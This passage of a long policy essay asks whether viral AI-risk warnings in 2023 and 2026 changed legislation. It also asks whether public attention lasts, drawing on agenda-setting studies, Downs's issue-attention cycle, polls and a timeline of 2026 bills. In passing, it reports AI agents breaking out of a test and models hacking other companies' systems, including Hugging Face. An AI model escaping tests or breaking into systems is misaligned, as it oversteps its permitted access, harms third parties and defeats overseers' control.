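| Random users | 2 | 1.5 |

Three points over 15 days is only 0.2 points a day. The influence in the other direction was even weaker. When members of Congress raised their attention by the same amount, Republican supporters raised theirs by 1.25 points if the members were Republicans and 0.75 if they were Democrats. The news media led all the other groups more than they followed them. Members of both parties therefore tended to follow their own supporters and the news more closely than they followed the wider public.

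Tweeting is the easiest way for politicians to respond, so these results concern the symbolic agenda. They may still indicate what politicians talk about elsewhere. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* cites research by Jeroen Peeters and colleagues, who found that politicians raised much the same issues in parliament, in the media and on Twitter. But Barberá and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out outside events as the cause of both sets of tweets.

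The choice of issues also limits what the study can show about AI risk. The software first derived its topics from the legislators' own tweets, so the study would have missed an issue that people discussed for two years while Congress ignored it. (Adding the public's and the media's tweets at that stage led to similar conclusions.) The strongest effect came from party supporters on issues they cared about, but AI risk was not clearly associated with either party in 2026. A Republican senator who wanted to follow Republican voters on superintelligence would have found it hard to tell what they thought. Data on whether Coxon's post spread mainly among one party's supporters would help show which members of Congress had a reason to respond.

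### Reading the news or reading the source

An online warning can reach politicians through the news, sometimes after passing from one outlet to another. In research that Walgrave and Van Aelst describe, Larry Bartels found that the New York Times influenced Congress only indirectly, by influencing ABC's television news. A 1983 experiment also found that after watching a television report, policymakers thought its subject was more important and government action more urgent.

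In the other route, politicians or their staff read the online content themselves. JD Vance told Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027", which is good evidence for this route. His remark doesn't show that the scenario's popularity brought it to his attention, because the New York Times had covered it on its first day and an aide or friend could have passed it on.

No response that required a sacrifice followed, either. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, since China might not pause. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes how the federal government went on to oppose states' attempts to regulate the most advanced models. Reading a warning evidently led Vance to voice concern in an interview, but he had other concerns too, including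 China.

A second piece of evidence for the direct route dates from September 3, 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, quotes messages that OpenAI's AI agents exchanged while breaking out of a test. In one, which began "OH MY GOD!", an agent reported discovering other agents. Independent investigators had described such messages in a 91-page technical report in late August, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). Sanders's staff could have taken the quotations from news stories about the report. But Sanders also invited one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to brief senators two weeks later, which suggests that his office knew the report itself. The report's value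 to a senator did not depend on how many people had shared it.

### What governments had already planned in 2023

On March 30, 2023, a day after newspapers covered the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI risk at the White House press briefing. He quoted an essay published on TIME's website the day before by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for two decades. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and wrote that everyone on Earth would die without a much longer halt. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, responded by describing existing policy, saying that the administration already had a process under way. The administration had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" the previous October, before the release of ChatGPT.

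Sam Altman testified at a Senate hearing on May 16, seven weeks after the pause letter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, had signed the letter. The better-known statement on extinction cannot have prompted the hearing, because the Center for AI Safety released it two weeks later. ChatGPT had been a sensation since the winter, which was reason enough for senators to question its maker, even without the letter.

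An online text did reach the Senate hearing, eight years after it was published. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out a line from a 2015 blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Within two sentences, Blumenthal moved from extinction to employment, suggesting that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

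In July, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified to the same subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei. That September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required licenses for the most advanced models, but Congress didn't pass it. The letters may have influenced whom the senators invited, but Bengio and Russell were among the world's most prominent AI researchers, so the senators could have found them anyway.

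Britain's response was more costly, and much of it came before the extinction statement. The government announced a taskforce on the models behind chatbots in mid-March 2023, before the pause letter, and gave it £100 million in April. On May 24, six days before the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. On June 7, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced an international AI safety summit. Eight days is very little time to conceive a summit and agree on it with Washington, so the statement probably gave Sunak a stronger argument for something his government already wanted to do.

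At the summit at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm from AI. Two days before it opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Walgrave and Van Aelst would expect a president to be able to act this quickly. The president's freedom to act alone also made the policy easy to undo, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. CSIS adds that later international meetings turned from safety toward investment and AI adoption.

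### Swedish politicians in the opinion pages

In leading Swedish newspapers, academics wrote more than twice as many opinion articles about AI as politicians did. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the papers' opinion and debate sections from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 articles that mentioned AI, 74 were actually about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people in business 15, politicians 14 and nongovernmental organizations 10. The other four had authors from both business and universities.

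Three researchers with different academic backgrounds divided the articles among themselves and judged whether each was mainly about short-term risk (such as biased facial recognition), long-term risk (which included hypothetical dangers and threats to humanity's existence), or no risk. Eleven articles dealt with long-term risk, and politicians wrote none of them. Most of the politicians' pieces made no argument about risk. The published breakdown covers only 12 of their 14 pieces, but Bruinsma and colleagues state that none concerned long-term risk. No computer scientist wrote about long-term risk either. The academics who did were mostly in mathematics, economics and philosophy, and all the contributions from mathematics came from one author.

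Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite was steering the debate. Their data show who wrote the articles, which is weaker evidence of who influenced whom. Editors choose what to print, and they may prefer an academic with an alarming argument to a minister with a plan for digital skills. Swedish politicians could also speak in parliament, and the European Union was making the main decisions about AI law. Still, the sample includes the seven months after the pause letter, when newspapers around the world were covering extinction. That gave Swedish politicians an obvious occasion to write about it, but none of those in the sample did.

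### Which responses of September 2026 came first

Lichtenberg called the political response to Coxon immediate and more bipartisan than the response to any earlier warning. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell." In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. ContentGrip reported that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI.

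None of these responses required much of the people who made them. A former minister can't negotiate a treaty, and a single representative can't convene Congress. Cruz's remark is the most interesting because he chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which decides the fate of much technology legislation. He could have shown how scared he was by putting an AI bill on the committee's calendar.

Several of the measures in that week's news were older than the post. ContentGrip lists Sanders's plan for a bill to pause advanced AI among the events of the day after the post, but Sanders and Casar had announced the bill five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted at the time that the bill's full text was not yet out and its support was unclear. The announcement cited incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken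 into other companies' computers.

Sanders had already introduced another Senate bill in March, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. His office's draft of that bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with a finding that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. Warnings such as Hinton's and the 2023 letters may therefore have supplied some of the bill's argument years after they were news.

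| Date in 2026 | Political action |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Sanders introduces the data center moratorium |
| June 4 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| July 23 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce part of it as the FRONTIER Act |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce the ban on superintelligence |
| **September 8** | **Coxon posts his resignation** |
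| September 9–10 | Cruz, Luna and others comment |
| September 16 | Date of Sanders's private Senate briefing |
| November 19 | Three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| By December 4 | Draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act |

The FRONTIER Act has the best-documented history. It began as part of a House draft bill that Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described on June 4. In that draft, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, proposed national rules that would override some state laws. The draft was 269 pages long, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Seven weeks later, they introduced its provisions on the most advanced models as a separate bill, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The bill would require large developers to publish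 transparency reports and submit to independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He thought the shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity a few days before the June draft. All of this happened while Coxon was still working at Anthropic or about to join it.

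Even a Senate bill reported just after the post probably predated it. At 4:46 a.m. on September 10, less than 33 hours after Coxon's first post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Senators rarely draft a bill and agree on it across party lines in a day and a half. This is a reason for caution about reports, such as The News International's, that the post itself brought senators together behind a bill.

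Despite this momentum, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published a week after the post, reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. The next morning, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate that day to pass his bill for a company-controlled "kill switch" by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably until the new Congress met.

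Sanders had set his briefing for the same day, with Cotra, Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the group behind the pause letter. Tegmark and Hinton had been giving such warnings in public for more than three years. Coxon's post could have persuaded more senators to attend, but the guest list suggests that the summer's hacks and a much older campaign prompted the briefing.

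### The bills of late 2026

By December the proposals had become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which the June draft would have done in some cases.

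Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

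The SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act, and Sanders and Casar's ban are all still far from becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Maloy. Sara Jacobs's office released its outline only on November 19, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has lost Republican support, because Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version. Unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

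As in 2023, the White House has acted while Congress is still drafting legislation. Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release as the Trump administration's existing approach, and report that its "SI Force" gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline imposes a cost on companies, which none of September's statements did.

### How much the post changed

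Coxon's post very probably prompted many of the statements, because dozens of politicians took up the subject within two days and no other event that week was as prominent. But lawmakers were discussing advanced AI well before then. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a House hearing in the summer of 2025 at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said AI should not be released "until we know it's safe."

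The evidence that online attention and news coverage lead to bills is much weaker. The Framework Podcast (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The same newsletter noted a bill on emerging technologies from Cruz and Senator Raphael Warnock, so Cruz was already working on the subject when he called the risk scary. On September 3, the day of Sanders's announcement, two other representatives introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams described as a set of voluntary guidelines. Congress had thus already produced several AI bills in the seven weeks before Coxon posted the resignation that 100 million people saw, in response to security incidents or for reasons that predated them.

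Online attention may still have sped up the legislation. Hashim and colleagues write that vague calls to do something about AI turned into concrete bill text within a few months. They overlook the 269 pages from June, but their account fits the SAFE AI Act, whose outline appeared ten weeks after the post. That was enough time to write an outline, but the same ten weeks included an election in which, as Sanders told CNN, AI became a major issue all over the country. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes him and cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A representative who had just spent two months hearing about AI from voters would have had reason to support a bill even without using X.

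The wording of the bills is weak evidence that an online document other than Coxon's influenced lawmakers. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities resemble the tools for "deliberately pacing" AI that company employees had requested in July's open letter. But Sanders and Casar had proposed a pause between the letter and the bill, and Amodei had published his essay on pacing, so the sponsors could have got the idea from any of them or thought of it themselves.

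On balance, the evidence suggests that online attention started a lot of talk, may have sped up one or two bills, and otherwise coincided with work already under way. Drafting records could change that judgment. For example, the copy of Sanders's data center bill on his website has a Senate drafting office stamp from 6:11 p.m. on March 24, the evening before he introduced it. If the first draft of the SAFE AI Act is dated August, Coxon's post could at most have helped it along. A mid-September date, along with an aide's note about the thread, would be the best evidence yet that a post can start a bill.

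## Whether attention to AI risk lasts

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, nearly four months after Jacob Coxon's post, the sponsors of the AI bills will have to rely on whatever public attention is left. The best-known theory of public attention suggests that most people will have moved on by then, but that some interest will remain.

The theory comes from Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs, an American economist, argued that public alarm over domestic "crises" mostly follows a cycle of its own and owes little to changes in the problem itself. The cycle has five stages:

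1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events frighten the public, which is also confident that the problem can be solved soon.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and would require sacrifices from large groups who benefit from the way things are.
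4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by then.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest."

Downs expected problems in the last stage of the cycle to get more attention on average than problems the public had never discovered. While people were alarmed, the government may have set up agencies and programs, and these tend to survive. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still existed after poverty had faded as a public issue. Citing Downs to predict that AI risk will vanish from view leaves out this part of his argument.

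Downs thought that only some problems would follow the cycle. These problems generally harmed a minority much more than they harmed most people, resulted from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were not, or were no longer, exciting in themselves. The public paid attention to riots in American cities while television showed them every night, and lost interest when the riots ended.

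AI risk comes from systems that benefit many people. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The harms of present systems fall mainly on minorities, such as job applicants whom biased software rejects, so most people have no daily reminder of them. Extinction would spare nobody, but it has no victims yet, so people have no daily reminder of that risk either.

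AI risk less easily meets Downs's requirement that a problem be dull. A model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company is exciting news, and more capable models may produce more such stories. Downs also wrote that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, but the danger from AI probably grows as the models improve, whether or not the public is paying attention. He expected optimism to accompany alarm, but there was little optimism in September 2026. The most widely quoted Anthropic researcher said his company had no plan clearly on track.

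### How well the cycle has held up

Downs based his cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it against the record of the American federal government from March 1933 to July 1982. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organization, reasoning that governments reorganize what they are paying attention to. Almost all policy areas had at least one clear peak decade. Commerce and agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defense in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s, and energy and the environment in the 1970s. The peak decade accounted for 67% of all activity on the environment, but only 29% on natural resources.

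Peters and Hogwood also report support for Downs's claim about the aftermath. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" twelve and a half, which makes later activity seem higher. In their own table, one of the five areas, education, peaked in the final period, so it had no aftermath to measure. They also left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s.

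Dividing the events in their table by the number of years in each period gives a more mixed result. Activity after the peak was higher in defense, international affairs and welfare, but about a fifth lower in transportation and more than a third lower in housing. Downs's prediction therefore held in three of the five areas where the table allows a comparison.

Peters and Hogwood measured public opinion with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade, and in four others government activity peaked in the following decade. The government acted first only in welfare. A government can evidently be busiest with a problem after the public has begun to lose interest, although data by decade can't show what happens in the weeks after a viral post.

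They made an exception for attention driven by outside events, noting that World War II could not be expected to drop out of the news just because people had grown tired of it. Whether attention to AI risk lasts depends largely on whether AI is more like the war or like poverty, which continued after the public lost interest. If serious incidents kept happening, AI would be more like the war.

### Limited room for problems

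Attention can also fall even when no one has considered the cost of a solution. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), treats public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other "public arenas" can each deal with only a limited number of problems at once, a limit called their carrying capacity. Problems compete for this space and need continuing drama to keep it. The arenas are linked, so a problem's success in one can help it grow in the others.

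Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarize the resulting hierarchy of problems. A few have celebrity status, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep attention on them, and most stay on the margins. AI risk spent years in the middle group, with its own charities, forums and researchers. If it loses celebrity status, it will probably return to that group rather than fall to the margins, because the people who kept attention on it before 2023 are still there and have far more money.

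Some evidence suggests that problems crowd one another out of the news. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) analyzed 271,854 American news articles about risks of all kinds from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks. They believe they are the first to show this effect with data. A pandemic is an extreme case, but a war or a financial crisis could have a similar effect on coverage of AI. The risk of extinction might then disappear from front pages even though nobody had become less worried about it.

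Bryce and colleagues also summarize earlier research on how long risks stay in the news. Coverage of a dramatic event soon drops off, while coverage of a continuing risk tends to rise and fall repeatedly. News about AI risk includes both. Interest in one researcher's resignation could end in two weeks, but that would not be evidence of how long interest in the risk behind it lasts.

### What a short surge can leave behind

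The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focus more on what governments do during a surge of attention. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, small communities of specialists handle most policy most of the time and change it slowly. Occasionally an issue reaches Congress and the president, newcomers demand change, and policy changes greatly in a short time. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* attributes these bursts partly to imitation and partly to the limits of human attention. People can consider only a few aspects of an issue at once, so their behavior can change suddenly when their attention shifts to a different one.

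*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings all rose together in the United States in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three kinds of attention then stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to specialists, who now had new programs and much bigger budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues don't claim to know whether the press, the public or Congress moved first, because each reinforced the others.

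Britain's AI taskforce is a small example of an organization outlasting the excitement in which it began. The government set it up in 2023, and it became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peters and Hogwood call the replacement of one organization by another "succession," and found that it is often the most common kind of change after a burst of new agencies. In American agriculture, successions made up 82% of all organizational events in the 1940s, after the New Deal had created many of the original bodies.

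President Biden's revoked executive order left much less behind. A regulator created by law, as in the American bills of December 2026, would be harder to undo. Unless one of those bills passes, the surge in attention will have produced little more than drafts. If one does pass, a few months of intense attention could affect AI companies for decades, even if newspapers stop covering AI risk the following week.

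### Telling a higher baseline from a slow decline

A simple model helps to separate a surge from any lasting change:

attention = baseline + surge × 2^(−t/h)

Here the baseline is the normal level of attention, the surge is the extra attention at the peak, t is the time since the peak, and h is the half-life, the time the surge takes to shrink by half.

In an invented example, newspapers normally publish 100 stories a day about AI risk. A resignation adds 900 a day at the peak, and this surge halves every 7 days. After 28 days it has fallen to about 56, so the model predicts about 156 stories that day. If newspapers publish 250 instead, subtracting the 56 leaves 194, which suggests the baseline has nearly doubled.

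A higher baseline is only one explanation for the 250 stories on day 28. The baseline could still be 100 if a new incident on day 21 added 188 stories at its peak and was still adding 94 a week later. The same is true if coverage declined more slowly, with a half-life of about 11 days. All three explanations fit the count on day 28, but they imply different counts later, provided nothing else happens.

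| Explanation | Stories on day 28 | Stories on day 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline has risen to 194 | 250 | 198 |
| New incident on day 21, old baseline | 250 | 109 |
| Half-life of about 11 days, old baseline | 250 | 125 |

A lasting rise in attention to AI risk is hard to measure because AI companies release models every few weeks, and each release brings its own stories. Researchers can limit the comparison to the quietest days of each season, or remove stories about known events, but neither method works perfectly when events overlap. A higher baseline and an unbroken run of small surges look the same to a newspaper reader, but only the higher baseline would last if the events stopped.

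The view counts reported up to that Sunday give a rough half-life for Coxon's first post. If the rate of new views declined steadily from the start, as in the model, it halved about every 14 hours or less. News coverage lasted longer, with reporters still writing about the resignation five days later, and the politicians' bills took months. A single half-life for attention would hide these differences between views, news coverage and legislation.

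By December 5, 88 days had passed since the post. Even if newspapers' interest in it had taken a full week to halve each time, only about a six-thousandth of the surge would have been left. Nearly all the AI risk stories of early December must therefore have been part of the baseline or prompted by newer events, such as the November 30 rumor about broken encryption. A large number of stories that week would not, on its own, mean that Coxon had changed anything.

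### Coverage of AI before and after ChatGPT

Interest in AI and funding for it have collapsed before, in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s. In a classic 2017 study, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed 30 years of New York Times coverage, starting in 1986. They found that discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI also grew in the later years. Newspapers were thus paying more attention to AI's dangers well before ChatGPT or the open letters of 2023, though from a low level.

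*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 by ten technology outlets, including Wired, The Verge and TechCrunch. The number of articles jumped in 2016 and again after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Business, investment, governance and regulation became more prominent topics in recent years. Positive and negative language both increased after 2022.

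All of these articles came from the outlets' own AI sections, which avoids having to choose keywords. But if editors started to file more stories under "AI," the count would rise even if coverage stayed the same. That could account for part of the jump in 2016, and it makes the series better evidence of changing topics than of changing volume.

*A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 news articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The number of articles surged while ChatGPT was a novelty, then settled at a stable level. Much of the coverage concerned education, professional work and governance.

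That looks like Downs's higher baseline, but any lasting coverage of ChatGPT would be an increase, because nobody wrote about it before it existed. A product with hundreds of millions of users also gives reporters new stories all the time. AI risk already had some coverage before 2022, so a higher baseline would mean that it now gets more than that in weeks when nothing dramatic happens.

A count of stories about one product can also fall while interest in AI grows. Chinese companies have developed their own language models, as Chen, Chen and Lu note in their study of ChatGPT coverage in China. A search for "ChatGPT" would have missed reporters who switched to writing about Baidu's model, even if they were covering AI more than ever.

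Whether attention to AI risk appears to last through 2027 would depend on the search terms used to track it. A count of stories that mention Coxon will fall almost to zero. A count of stories that mention extinction may fall too, while reporters write more about the hacking, job losses or failed safety tests that worried Coxon's supporters.

### News and searches since 2023

The published studies of news coverage end too early to show whether attention to AI risk lasts. Allaham and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of AI stories mentioned existential risk, but their data end in October 2024. The ChatGPT study's data end a month later, so neither covers the events of 2026. Coverage of existential risk could also grow while its share of AI stories stayed the same. If newspapers published twice as many AI stories and 3% still mentioned existential risk, readers would see twice as many stories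 that mention it.

Individual articles show that coverage of AI's dangers continued after September 2026. Newspapers reported new polls for the rest of that month, local television carried the encryption rumor at the end of November, and the new bills got their own stories in December. These examples can't show whether there were more such stories than in, say, June.

Internet search data cover a longer period but measure attention more narrowly. Trippenbach and colleagues reported low figures for "AI extinction", but those figures end in late 2025. Extending them to September 2026 might not help much, because someone alarmed by Coxon's thread would probably have searched for Coxon, Anthropic or "AI 2030" instead.

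### Concern is not the same as attention

Polls seem to show fear of extinction rising quickly. In the YouGov survey of October 2025, 53% of American adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on September 16, 2026, eight days after Coxon's post. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

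The figures rise by ten points each time, but the pollsters asked different questions. The September 16 poll is apparently the one Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributes to Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. A person can see a moderate risk of something unlikely, and can be concerned about a risk they consider small, so the same people could have given all three answers in the same week.

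According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. With only two dates to compare, the rise among liberals could have been gradual or could have come mostly from the events of 2026.

A partisan split might help keep the issue in the news. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who argued that journalists find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus. Hayes also argued that coverage of a problem falls unless new events keep drawing reporters back. If Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about superintelligence as they do about guns, reporters would have a conflict to cover between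 incidents. But such a split could also end the cross-party support that the 2026 bills depended on.

Since March 2026, Reuters/Ipsos polls have included a question on whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults chose "negative" in September, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. The margin of error was three points for a single poll and is larger for the difference between two, so this rise could be due to chance. The question also covers AI's effects in general rather than AI risk specifically. Even so, a monthly series with fixed wording could show whether the negative share stayed above its August level in the autumn.

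All these polls measure worry, which is different from attention. A person may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity and then not think about it for a month. The Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to measuring attention, with 69% saying they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development. It was taken less than two weeks after Coxon's post, so the figure shows how many people the story had reached but not how long they kept thinking about it.

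Rankings of problems are a better guide to salience and are much less dramatic. Trippenbach and colleagues describe polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. But in their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In September 2026, AI was still only 29th among American voters' concerns, despite its rapid rise. Fear of AI was already widespread before then, so the larger change may be in how often people think of AI when they think about politics.

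Political attention followed yet another timetable. After a first rush of statements, attention in Congress seemed to have collapsed by mid-September, but stronger bills followed in November and December. By then, few people can still have been discovering Coxon's thread. Congress may therefore be busiest with AI risk when the public and the press are relatively quiet, much as Peters and Hogwood found over longer periods.

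### Bust, repeated surges or absorption

The idea of a single boom and bust fits 2023 to 2025 quite well. The letters of 2023 caused alarm, governments held a summit and promised action, and later summits turned to investment. As more people used AI, its benefits became clearer, and so did what people would lose by giving them up. On this reading, the events of 2026 were the occasional recurrences that Downs expected in his final stage, but they were large. Coxon's warning got far more views than any earlier resignation post, and more AI bills reached the drafting stage in 2026 than one would expect for a fading issue.

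A series of surges on a rising baseline better explains attention to AI risk in 2026. The hacks, the February essays and the September resignation all came within one year, and each reached people who already knew something about the subject. AI's rise in the ranking of voters' concerns and the growth of worry among liberals also suggest a rising baseline. So does the growing number of people whose job is to keep attention on the subject, from campaigners to government safety testers. But none of this measures what newspapers publish in weeks without an incident, and 2026 has had hardly any such weeks.

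Nuclear war is probably the closest precedent for public fear of extinction, and that fear has come in waves, including one in the early 1980s. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the television film The Day After affected opinion in 1983, and they argue that it did so because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. AI has caused no comparable disaster. If their argument is right, warnings about superintelligence will regain attention less easily than warnings about nuclear war did, unless there is a serious accident that people remember.

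The remaining possibility is that extinction fades as a separate subject but still comes up in coverage of others. Downs wrote that parts of an old problem may become attached to whichever problem dominates next. Jobs, data centers and computer security are the obvious candidates, because they affect people now and newspapers already have reporters who cover them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they worried about jobs but expected scientific advances. Quinnipiac found much more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

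If AI risk is absorbed into issues such as jobs and electricity prices, AI would stay in the news, but voters would ask politicians for different things. Those who worry about jobs may ask for retraining or unemployment benefits, which would not make superintelligence safer. Absorption can also help people who warn about extinction. Bernie Sanders's bill to stop the construction of data centers opens with experts' warnings of catastrophe, so a local argument about electricity prices brought those warnings into a Senate bill.

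The evidence so far fits a mixture of repeated surges and absorption better than a single boom and bust. It is still a guess that extinction itself now has a higher baseline of coverage. Testing this would require counting stories mainly about extinction separately from stories about jobs, energy or security that mention it, on the quietest days of each season from 2023 onward. If stories mainly about extinction return to their old level while passing mentions increase, absorption will be the better description. If both fall back by the summer of 2027 despite new models and incidents, Downs's pessimism about public attention will look justified.
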